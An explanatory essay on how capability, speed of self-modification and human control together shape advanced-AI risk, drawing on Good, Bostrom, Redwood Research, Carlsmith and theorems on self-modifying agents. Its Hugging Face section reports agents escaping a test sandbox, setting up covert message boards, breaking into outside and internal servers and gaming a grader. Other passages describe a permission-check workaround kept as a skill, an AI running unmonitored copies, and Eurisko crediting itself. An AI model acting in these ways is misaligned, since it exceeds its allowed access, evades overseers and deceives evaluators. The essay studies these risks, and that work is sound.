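# How capability, speed of self-modification and control together determine the risk from advanced AI

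## What do capability, self-modification and control mean here?

AI systems already do part of the work of building better AI systems, and much of the worry about catastrophic AI risk starts there. In the usual account, a machine that is good enough at AI research improves itself, the improved machine does the same with more skill, and people soon face something far more intelligent than they are. By October 2026, leaders and researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI firms had spent a month publicly warning about how fast their systems seemed to be slipping out of human control, according to Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, an interview with the law professor Jonathan Zittrain.

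That account combines what a system can do, how quickly it changes and who controls the changes. In the story all three change together, but they can also vary separately. For example, a very capable system can stay the same for years, while a weak one can rewrite itself every minute. Working out how much each factor contributes to the danger first requires defining some terms, because the everyday words each have several meanings.

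### Risk, and capability as a profile

The EU's AI Act defines risk in terms of the probability of a harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition. The simplest way to combine the two numbers is to multiply them. A fault with a 1 in 100 chance per year of doing €1 million of damage then carries the same risk, €10,000 a year, as a fault with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of doing €100 million of damage.

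When harms are very large, multiplying probability by severity can make a disaster that people recover from look equivalent to one that they don't. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate the two for this reason in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, and any severity scale for AI has to do the same. The product is still useful for checking claims about risk. Greater capability, faster self-modification or weaker control can add to risk only by making some harm more likely or more severe, and anyone who claims that one of them is dangerous should be able to say which it does. The harm can start from misuse, malfunction or *misalignment*, meaning that a system pursues ends its developers or users did not intend.

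A system's *capability level* is what it can do at a given moment, measured by the tasks it completes and how reliably it completes them. It is a profile of many skills, and the profiles of current systems are uneven, or "jagged", as Bengio and colleagues call them. The same system does well on hard graduate-level science questions and fails at some basic tasks. A single index hides this unevenness. If one system scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in operating a computer, and another scores 60 in both, both average 60, but they differ greatly in the skills relevant to breaking into computer networks.

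How fast capability appears to grow also depends on the scale used to measure it, which Ord (2026) illustrates with chess in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds of one player beating another. If a chess program gains the same number of Elo points every year, its progress is linear on the Elo scale and exponential on the scale of odds. A statement such as "the system became twice as capable" therefore means little without a specified scale, and Ord sees no consensus on what a general scale of intelligence should measure. Some researchers would measure a system's skills, while others would measure how efficiently it acquires them.

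### Four things that go by the name of self-improvement

The mildest form is *learning within one task*. A language model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and writes a better one. None of this carries over to the next task, which starts from the same model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the research, warns that "self-improvement" covers different processes, including this kind of revision, training on self-generated data, agents that rewrite their own code and systems that conduct AI research.

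*Self-modification*, in the sense that matters for risk, is a lasting change that a system helps make to its own weights (the numerical connection strengths that training sets), memory, tools, code or training process. A system can change a great deal while its weights stay the same. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) points out that the underlying models are often frozen today, while much of the performance of an agent (a model that takes actions through software tools) depends on the code around the model. This code, called the *scaffold*, determines what information the model receives, which tools it can call and how it checks its work, and an agent can rewrite all of it.

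A system can make a lasting improvement without changing how it learns. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of work on robots, separates capability from the process that improves it, φ, using the example of a robot that learns to grasp. A robot that practises and keeps its better grip has improved, but as long as φ stays the same from round to round ($\varphi_{t+1} = \varphi_t$), it is still learning in the way its engineers set. φ changes if the robot also revises how it practises and uses the revision in later practice. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) turns this distinction into a test that also works for software, by asking whether the change that the system keeps alters how the next improvement comes about.

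The next case is *AI that helps to build its successor*, with people still involved. This is well under way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites automated search for neural network designs, automated tuning of training settings and AI-assisted chip design, along with the more diffuse help that researchers get with writing code and planning experiments. These systems help improve a later system but do not edit themselves.

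The *fully autonomous* version is at the far end. Anthropic, quoted in the Harvard Gazette, describes it as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Public warnings are often about this version, so readers who later hear that "self-improvement has begun" may think machines no longer need people, even if the report is about coding assistants.

Writers disagree about which of these counts as *recursive self-improvement*. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* uses the term only when the system revises the mechanism that improves it. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires that the AI take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications and use the revised system both for its ordinary work and for further improvement. Ord uses the term most broadly. He includes cases where people still do almost all the work or AI does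 all of it, systems that improve their own files or build a new system from scratch, and loops whose gains soon dwindle.

The wide sense is better for thinking about risk because it leaves open how autonomous the process is and how large the gains are, which a narrow definition would settle in advance. In that sense, recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI improves AI development and the improved AI contributes more to the next round, with or without humans taking part. A single program rewriting its own source code is only a special case. Ord's examples include AI that designs better chips and AI that makes the next model cheaper to train. These improve a whole line of systems, together with the laboratory, factories and staff that produce it. Zittrain compares the process to descent, in which a system has a child, the child has a child, and each is supposed to be better than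 its parent.

A loop of this kind can have very little effect. For example, developers use a tool, the tool improves, and they work slightly faster, but the effect then dies away. The loop is *self-amplifying* only when a small gain leads to a larger gain in the next round.

### Step size and generation time

The *rate of change* of a system, or of a line of systems, is how much it changes per unit of time. Its two components are the size of each step and the *generation time*, which is how long an improvement takes to go through the development loop once and help produce the next one. Ord borrows the term "generation time" from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

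Take two systems and assume, for the sake of the example, a scale on which ratios make sense. System A gets a new version once a year, and each version is four times as capable as the one before. System B gets a new version every month, and each is about 12.2% more capable. Twelve steps of 12.2% compound to a factor of four, so after a year the two are level. Ord's formula for the doubling time gives the same verdict. If $T$ is the generation time and $A_n / A_{n-1}$ the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies capability, then

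$$D = \frac{T}{\log_2 (A_n / A_{n-1})}$$

For System A this is 12 months divided by 2, and for System B it is 1 month divided by one sixth, so both double every six months.

Systems A and B pose quite different problems for testers, even though they would look identical on a chart with one point per year. System A makes one very large jump, and testers then have a year to study it. System B makes only small jumps, but by the time a three-month test is finished, the system has been updated three times and the results describe an old version.

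Real loops differ in length by far more than this. In Ord's examples, redesigning a scaffold takes seconds, developing a better way to train a model takes months, and developing a successor to the light-based process that prints today's most advanced chips takes decades. The short loops can change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, and he expects them to run out of improvements soon if everything else stays fixed. Frequent changes are therefore weak evidence of rapid progress.

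### Control as five separate acts

For any change in a development loop, somebody or something has to *propose* it, *test* it, *select* it from among the alternatives, *approve* it for use and, if it turns out badly, *reverse* it. The *locus of control* is the set of people, systems or processes that perform these acts. It can be spread widely, so "Is a human in control?" is too coarse a question. For example, five parties might share control of one system. An agent proposes twenty edits to its own code overnight, a test suite written by engineers scores them, a script keeps the highest scorer, a manager approves its release the next morning, and the operations team holds the backup that would undo it.

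Experiments already divide the acts in these ways. *COEVO* (2026) presents a training method that alternates between updating a model's weights and revising its system prompt, the standing instructions under which it works. An accepted prompt shapes the experience from which the next weight update learns, so each kind of change affects the other. The researchers keep the task objective, the optimizer, the evaluator and the interface to the outside fixed.

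The *evaluator* is the test, score, model or person that determines which changes are kept. Zittrain asks how anyone would know what counts as "better" over many generations, and suggests that refining the definition might become one of the jobs people hand to each new AI. People could then approve every release and still lose control of the direction of development, because the candidates they see would have passed a test they did not set.

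The law and the phrase "human in the loop" usually concern approval. Bengio and colleagues describe "human in the loop" as an arrangement in which people review and approve an automated system's actions before the system carries them out. The AI Act also has a term for changes that make an earlier approval out of date. A "substantial modification" is a change after release that the provider's original assessment did not foresee, and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

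The ability to reverse a change is the part of control that people can lose most abruptly. Developers of self-modifying software can keep this ability by storing old versions and rolling back to them, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* lists rollback among the safeguards such systems need. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that publishes a model's weights for download loses this ability because it cannot recall the copies. This is true even if the model is entirely static, so control over a change is separate from the speed of change.

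Whoever can perform these acts also needs time to perform them well. *Oversight lag* is the time overseers need to understand a changed system and adapt their safeguards to it. The *oversight gap* is the difference in capability between the system now running and the last one they understood and tested. The same lag can occur with a small gap or a huge one.

### Where the link between intelligence and speed comes from

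The classic argument comes from the mathematician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965) defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

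Good called this machine the last invention that people need ever make, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century, as organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* shows. The forecast was wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on it. People who quote him often omit a condition, which appears in the longer quotation in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* People can leave inventing to the machine only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Control was therefore part of the argument from the start, but only as a condition on the machine's temperament. The argument doesn't cover who tests and approves the successive designs.

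Good's reasoning also has a gap, because even if each machine can design a better one, the next might be only slightly better or take a long time to design. If every generation took ten years and added half as much improvement as the last, the improvements would continue forever without amounting to an explosion.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put speed into the argument explicitly in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, gives his formula:

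$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

*Optimization power* is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and *recalcitrance* is how much effort each gain in intelligence takes. Suppose one point of intelligence takes 10 units of effort. If human researchers supply 100 units a year, the system gains 10 points a year. If the system contributes another 100 units of its own, it gains 20 points a year. Bostrom calls the point beyond which a system's own work mainly drives its improvement the *crossover*. In this example, it comes when the system's contribution passes 100 units a year. Smarter systems can contribute more, so after the crossover each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next one, and improvement speeds up unless recalcitrance rises as fast as the effort.

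*Superintelligence 6* uses Google search to illustrate how far a useful tool can be from crossover. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, its staff might spend only 0.5% of their working hours on searches, so they would save 0.05% of their time and the next round of improvements would arrive barely sooner. The summary also expresses doubt about Bostrom's case for a fast transition. It identifies the most disputable step as the inference from rapid progress before the crossover to either an explosion or an imminent crossover. The ratio is true by definition, so the dispute is about how its two terms behave.

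In both arguments speed depends on intelligence. Good's machine must surpass people before the explosion begins, and Bostrom's feedback takes hold once the system is able enough to do most of the work. But the ratio allows for other cases. People can supply the effort while the system stays passive, and a system of modest ability can change quickly where change happens to be easy. Capability and self-modification can therefore vary separately, which gives four combinations:

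| | Self-modification absent | Self-modification fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability low** | An email spam filter with fixed settings | A weak agent that redesigns its own scaffold every few seconds |
| **Capability high** | A leading AI model with frozen weights and no lasting memory | A system that designs and trains its own successors without people (hypothetical) |

The spam filter is an easy case, and *Risk levels*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists such filters among the applications that pose no particular risk. Good and Bostrom were worried about the system that builds its own successors. That system combines high capability with fast change, so we can't use it to tell which of the two does the harm. For that we need the other two cases, the frozen model and the weak agent. If danger depends on intelligence alone, the frozen model should be nearly as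 dangerous as the self-building one, and the weak agent should be as harmless as the spam filter however often it rewrites itself. None of the four descriptions specifies who proposes, tests, selects, approves or can reverse the changes.

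## Does risk grow with capability alone?

A frozen model is a good test of whether intelligence is dangerous by itself, because after training the only things that change are the tasks, tools and permissions people give it. There are good reasons to expect a more capable frozen model to be more dangerous. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even when nobody can be sure they are trustworthy, breaks these reasons down in *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*

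### How capability adds to risk

Greater capability may make a system more likely to have bad aims. More capable models can do more *opaque reasoning*, which happens inside the network and never appears as readable text. Redwood thinks a model that is good at this is more likely to start strategically deceiving its developers and working against them (*egregious misalignment*) without the developers noticing the problem or training it out. Redwood also expects future capability gains to come increasingly from methods that make misalignment more likely, such as reinforcement learning on long tasks, where the developer rewards the model for succeeding.

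People also trust more capable systems with more responsibility. A company has little reason to let a mediocre agent run its servers unsupervised, but a highly capable one could save it a lot of work. Redwood therefore expects companies to run powerful systems autonomously, at massive scale and with wide *affordances* (the permissions and tools that determine what a system can act on). A misaligned system would then have more chances to do damage, and fewer people would be checking its work.

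A capable system is also better at causing trouble if it tries to. Skill helps it sabotage computer security or safety research unnoticed while it is still doing its assigned job. It also helps the system escape its developer's control, for example by running copies of itself that nobody monitors. To take over after escaping, the system would still have to out-compete humanity. Redwood points out that this would be hard even if the developer were as reckless as possible and the escape were easy.

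Redwood expects risk to rise steeply around the point when AI can replace large fractions of human intellectual work, because several things get worse at once. Risk would go up eightfold, for example, if one advance in capability doubled the chance that a system has bad aims, the chance that it has enough access to act on them, and the chance that it then succeeds.

Redwood's guesses, which it calls very uncertain, also have risk rising steeply with capability. For systems that triple the speed of AI research and development, it puts the risk at roughly the equivalent of a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. It guesses about 5%, or 20 times as much, for systems that speed up the work tenfold, and 25% for systems just capable enough to do all of it without people. These figures assume that the company developing the AI makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. Redwood also measures capability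 by how much a system accelerates AI research, which is the skill most relevant to self-improvement, so its figures can't be used to separate the danger of a capable system from the danger of a fast-changing one.

Only one of the mechanisms Redwood describes, skill at causing harm, depends directly on capability. The system's aims depend on how its developers train it, and Redwood expects substantially lower risk if models keep reasoning in legible text. The system's access depends on whoever deploys it. The push for capability gives companies a reason to use opaque methods, which may produce the best models, and to grant wide permissions, which make agents more useful, but companies can resist that pressure. Redwood also expects serious misalignment to become plausible well before the overall risk is high, so for a while a system might have bad aims but little ability to act on them.

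### Planning and strategic awareness

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) lists three properties a system would need before its misalignment could threaten humanity as a whole. The first is *advanced capability*, which means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. The second is *agentic planning*, which means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. The third is *strategic awareness*, which means that this model is good enough to predict the effects of gaining power over people. Such a system could work out, about as well as a human can, what would happen if it got more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

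Advanced capability is a matter of capability, though only certain skills count. Strategic awareness depends partly on capability, because it takes knowledge, but the system must also use that knowledge in its plans. Agentic planning is even less a matter of capability alone. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request can produce plans, but Carlsmith counts it as an agentic planner only if it chooses its outputs to promote its objectives.

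Carlsmith contrasts a misaligned agent with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and contain but isn't trying to spread. A system that doesn't seek power can still do a lot of harm, and some routes to catastrophe may need no agent at all, but such a system won't resist when people intervene. A strategically aware planner with bad objectives might resist, because power helps with almost any objective.

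Carlsmith's argument for existential catastrophe has six premises, and only the first is about whether such systems are feasible. The others concern people's incentives to build them, the difficulty of building versions that don't seek power, what the systems do after release, whether the damage grows until humanity is permanently disempowered, and whether that would be an existential catastrophe. He gave each premise a rough probability and estimated about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. A year later, he raised the estimate to more than 10%. He had not yet heard of a capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubted that one exists.

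### Superhuman at one thing

AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, shows that an AI can become highly capable without posing any risk of takeover. It counts as an agentic planner by Carlsmith's standard, but its model of the world covers only the Go board, so a stronger AlphaGo would only be better at Go.

AI models that predict protein structures are even further from Carlsmith's description. He lists classifying proteins among the tasks that don't seem to require planning or strategic awareness, at least at current levels of performance. Someone could misuse a biological model, but that person would supply both the aim and the plan.

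One could reserve the word "capable" for systems with general capability, which would exclude these programs. That's a reasonable definition, but it changes the claim, because risk would then depend on which capabilities a system has.

A more worrying objection is that goals and access may be easy to add. A general model that only answers questions becomes an agent once developers put a scaffold around it and give it a task, and they have commercial reasons to do this. So the safety record of game engines is weak evidence about the safety of general systems, even those that people currently use only as tools.

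### The Hugging Face incident

Neither Redwood's mechanisms nor Carlsmith's conditions require a system to modify itself, and Carlsmith explicitly leaves self-modification out of his definition of a planner. Krakovna (2015) argued in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* that dismissing Good's explosion is not enough to dismiss the danger, as some sceptics had thought it was. The other dangers she lists include the pressure to build ever more powerful systems, the difficulty of containing a system with internet access, and goals that people specify badly. In her example of a badly specified goal, researchers used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, and the program produced a makeshift radio that picked up oscillations from nearby computers.

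A similar incident in July 2026 involved much more capable systems. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when agents running on them escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model, which ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

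The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Their test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up. They found ways to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another through shared software. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, counted about 1,200 agents using the improvised message board between 7 and 13 July.

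Some of the agents looked for test answers at Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers, gained full control of at least one, and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform and a limited amount of private data. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. The agents gained nothing. Most already had the correct answer to their task, but they had read online that the grader would also check how they found it, which OpenAI's version did not do. An employee who helped write Hugging Face's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

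Most of this comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in how the story was presented. The outside check was short. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July.

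The model's weights were almost certainly fixed during the break-in. OpenAI began the relevant training runs in May and June, and the break-in happened during July's evaluations, which test a model without training it. But the agents shared a memory, because they could read one another's notes. Lasting changes to memory are a form of self-modification, and OpenAI believes that pooling work this way let the agents do far more than any of them could have done alone.

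When OpenAI rebuilt the shared software in early July, it accidentally wiped a message board that had grown up during training. By 8 July, agents had set up another. Since the old notes were gone, the tendency to look for such channels must have come from the weights or from the conditions of the test.

A less capable model probably couldn't have done any of this, since the agents had to discover and combine several unknown security flaws. But OpenAI's explanation also includes training that rewarded cheating, tasks with no sensible way to give up, and weak barriers between the agents and the outside world. One of its teams had noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't understand how significant they were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such missed signals. The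 same model would have been much less dangerous in a properly isolated environment.

### Do more capable models misbehave more?

OpenAI's investigators found that some kinds of misbehaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Agents in the run more often searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and communicated through channels they weren't supposed to use. OpenAI also reports that cheating has become more complex as its models have become more capable. But training changes a model's habits as well as its skills, and this run reinforced cheating, so the rising rates don't show how much of the change came from greater skill.

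Comparing different models on the same tasks avoids some of this difficulty. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *The Hot Mess of AI* to test whether a model fails in the same way each time. We'd expect consistent failures from a system pursuing the wrong goal, while erratic failures are more like industrial accidents. One of the researchers, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), had argued that fears about superintelligence assume a "supercoherent" system, even though humans are clever and often incoherent.

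The researchers generally gave a model each task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and *variance* is how much its answers differ from each other. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always errs in the same way and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

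This measure is easy to misread, as some invented numbers show:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Large model | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 50% |

The large model makes fewer errors and gives more consistent answers, but its error-incoherence is twice as high. So a rise in error-incoherence doesn't mean that a model has become more erratic overall.

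Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent the longer models reasoned or the more actions they took. This was true even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task.

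Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

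Critics objected to both the wording and the inference. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM complained that the researchers switched between their technical measure of "incoherence" and the word's ordinary meaning. In the comments, the researchers agreed that some of their writing had overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence, but they stood by the findings. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the effect of long reasoning might come from the questions rather than the models, because on many questions a long argument can make more of the answer choices look plausible than a short one can.

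The experiments used 2025 models, which are well behind the systems of late 2026, and they measured what kind of errors models make. They don't establish that more capable models misbehave more often, and total error fell as model size increased in the tests that compared sizes. Erratic failure wouldn't be very reassuring in a powerful system either. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that humans control the earth even though they sabotage themselves.

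Hägele and colleagues also describe an exception. If developers train a model towards the wrong objective, greater capability can reduce its other errors, leaving mostly the consistent pursuit of that objective. The Hugging Face agents seem closer to this exception than to an industrial accident. They got in each other's way and sometimes ignored requests to stop, but many spent days trying to satisfy a grader.

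### From intelligence to power

A misaligned system would still have to turn its intelligence into power over people. Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that this is harder than it looks, because humans don't owe their power mainly to individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from the knowledge other people have accumulated and from living among people who coordinate well.

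If that's right, a machine somewhat smarter than any person shouldn't be able to match the achievements of a whole society. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though one of them was the famously brilliant mathematician John von Neumann.

She adds that greater intelligence often fails to bring control. Elephants don't rule gnats, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty matter too, and people might not give these to AI systems. An AI agent would also compete with people who have AI tools of their own, so its advantage could be much smaller than it would be over unaided people. Carlsmith responds to the common claim that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are smarter by noting that chimpanzees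 are much smarter than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

Readers who replied to Grace argued that small advantages can be enough to win. A slightly better military tactic can win a war, and a company with slightly better judgment can out-compete most of its rivals. They also expected two AI systems working together to beat a human working with an AI, because the machines would think and communicate faster. They pointed out that studies of IQ and income usually stop at an IQ of around 130, while people above that level may own much of the world's wealth.

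Grace's strongest point may also support the opposing view. She thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. If human power comes from shared knowledge, then agents that can share what they know are more worrying than a single clever machine. The Hugging Face agents built up a little shared knowledge within days and divided the work among themselves. This is very far from taking over the world, but closer to Bob's situation than to Alice's.

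Grace's objections are therefore strongest against the idea that one system, a little smarter than people, would quickly overpower everybody, and weaker if companies have already connected large numbers of capable agents to important systems. She concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but didn't see how anyone could consider it overwhelmingly likely.

### The ceiling on harm

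Capability mainly limits how much harm a system can do. A model that can't find security flaws or persuade someone to hand over a password won't break into a well-protected server, whatever its aims. How likely a system is to do harm, and how close that harm comes to the limit, depends much more on its aims, its access and the people watching it than on its capability.

Suppose a company runs the same model in two places. One copy works offline, and an employee reads everything it produces. The other has internet access and the company's passwords, and nobody checks its work. Say either could do €100 million of damage at worst, and the yearly chance of this is 1 in 100,000 for the supervised copy and 1 in 1,000 for the other. The risk is then €1,000 a year for the supervised copy and €100,000 for the other, although both would get the same score on every capability test.

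Better tools also raise the limit, as does letting many copies of the model pool their work. Pooling is how the agents in July went beyond what tests of a single agent would have suggested. Fixed weights keep one part of the limit in place, but an agent that can rewrite its own scaffold may be able to raise the limit, even if it starts out weak.

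## Can a system of low capability become dangerous by modifying itself?

An agent that edits itself runs a risk that a fixed agent does not. Each edit replaces the agent with a slightly different one, and whoever makes the edit has to predict how the new agent will behave. When the agent makes its own edits, the accuracy of that prediction depends on the agent's ability. In theory, a capable enough agent would always predict correctly.

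### Why a perfect agent keeps its goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that chooses, at every step, both what to do in the world and which *policy* to follow next. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every situation the agent could be in. The agent also has a *utility function*, which gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and it tries to maximise its total score over time.

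One of their examples is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The interface has a bug that lets the agent replace its utility function with one that awards full marks whatever happens. Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how it calculates the value of doing so:

- If it scores the future by the goals it will have then, it makes the edit, because the edited version always gets full marks.
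- If it uses its present goals but ignores the effect of the edit on its later behaviour, it sees no difference between editing and not editing. It could wreck itself by accident.
- If it uses its present goals and correctly predicts how the edited version will behave, it expects that version to play worse chess and leaves its goals alone.

The main theorem is about the third agent. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far, $\pi_1$ the agent's first policy and $\pi_t$ the one it follows at step $t$. Let $Q_1(h, a)$ be the total future score that the agent can expect from action $a$, by its original goals. Then

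$$Q_1(h, \pi_t(h)) = Q_1(h, \pi_1(h))$$

So however often the agent has rewritten itself, its latest action is as good as the one its first version would have chosen.

The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent's current policy always picks the best action by its original goals. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so a replacement policy that would do worse after even one of them has a strictly lower expected score, and a perfect agent won't choose it. Any replacement it does choose must therefore also act perfectly, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

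The theorem allows the agent to make any edit at any time, but it needs strong assumptions. The agent's initial policy must be exactly optimal, and the agent must know what each edit will do. The utility function can't reward or punish editing as such, and edits can affect the world only through the agent's later actions. An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also required that the agent edit itself only when it gained from doing so. Everitt and colleagues removed that condition.

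The guarantee is only that an agent with perfect foresight will not accidentally drift from the goals it started with. If its designers specified those goals badly, foresight makes the mistake harder to undo, because the agent keeps the bad goals and resists attempts to correct them.

### How small errors can grow

Real agents aren't perfect, and *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens if the first policy is only nearly optimal. The agent starts as an *ε-optimizer*, meaning its expected total score is at most ε below the best possible. It also *discounts* the future, so a reward one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1.

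By step $t$, the expected future score that the agent has lost through self-modification can be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The second term is the highest total score there is, so it stands for losing everything. The first term grows exponentially.

A loss of δ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ when valued from the start. Being nearly optimal at the start only keeps this discounted loss below ε, so δ can grow to $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. Tětek and colleagues also constructed a case that comes close to this limit. The agent switches from one policy to the next in a fixed sequence, in which the early policies act perfectly and the later ones always choose the worst action. The whole sequence still counts as nearly optimal at the start because the collapse is so far off.

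With γ = 0.99, for example, the highest total score is 100. If the agent is allowed an error of 1 point, the possible loss is 2.7 points after 100 steps, 20 after 300, and the full 100 after 459.

This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues assume that no human steps in to correct the agent. The exponential growth comes from both the discounting and the error. If people cared as little about the distant future as the agent does, they would lose only ε. But developers may make an agent short-sighted because long-term planning takes too much computation, while still wanting it to work properly in ten years.

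The theorem is about agents that choose actions badly, which is one kind of low capability. Tětek and colleagues found that slightly wrong goals, slightly wrong beliefs and too much impatience don't compound in this way. An agent that knows little could still edit itself safely if it reasoned perfectly from what it knew. No real system reasons perfectly, and a weak system is likely to fall further short than a strong one.

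Greater accuracy also delays failure less than one might expect. With an error limit of 0.01 points instead of 1, the agent in the example would be a hundred times more accurate, but it could still lose everything after 917 steps, about twice as many as before.

In both theorems, though, "loss" means a lower score by the agent's original goals. An agent that edits itself into uselessness has lost everything by that measure but endangers nobody. Self-modification can make a weak agent dangerous only if some of the changes are harmful and those changes last.

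### How a harmful change survives

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) explains how an agent can become dangerous by modifying itself without intending to. Suppose two coding agents each find a way around a permission check that blocks their work. The first keeps no record of the workaround, but the second stores it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for completing the task, and uses the skill again in later jobs. If developers then train a model on records of those jobs, the model may learn the same workaround, and deleting the original task wouldn't remove it.

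Gong and colleagues divide the process into *variation*, *selection* and *inheritance*, as in biological evolution. Without its random element, their equation for one round comes down to

$$S_{t+1} = F\left(S_t,\ J_t\left(U_t(S_t, X_t)\right)\right)$$

Here $S_t$ is the system at round $t$, including its hardware, weights, memory, skills and tools, and $X_t$ is the experience it learns from. The updater $U_t$ uses both to generate a set of candidate changes (variation), and the evaluator $J_t$ guides the selection of one. $F$ then adds that change to the system, and the next round inherits the result, $S_{t+1}$.

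The equation has no term for the system's capability and does not require the chosen change to be an improvement. In the example, the workaround is kept because the evaluator checks only whether the agent finished the task, not how it got past the permission check.

An evaluator that favors harmful updates can make a system worse than random choice would. In an example from Gong and colleagues, one proposed update leads to harmful actions 10% of the time and another 30%. Choosing between them at random would give an average of 20%. An evaluator that always chooses the second, perhaps because it completes more tasks, raises the rate to 30%.

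Gong and colleagues classify self-improving systems along three dimensions. *Persistence* is how long a change has an effect. *Mutable scope* is what the system can change, from its answers and its memory up to its own evaluator and update procedure. *Loop closure* is how much of the process runs without outside help. They stress that these dimensions aren't levels of intelligence and don't have to rise together. A simple agent with a permanent skill library, permission to edit its own tests and nobody reviewing its changes would rank high on all three.

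Mutable scope, meaning which parts of itself a system can change, matters especially because some changes affect all later ones. An unsafe skill does harm only in the tasks that use it, but if an agent removes the security check from the procedure that admits new skills, every later skill is added without that check.

### Eurisko and the Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known early case is Eurisko, a program with very little intelligence by today's standards, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed around 1980. It worked with rules of thumb called heuristics, and it could write new ones and revise old ones. Each heuristic had a number for its worth, which went up when it contributed to a valuable discovery. In 1983, Lenat described a new heuristic whose worth quickly rose almost to the maximum, although it hadn't discovered anything. Whenever the program made a valuable discovery,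 this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers.

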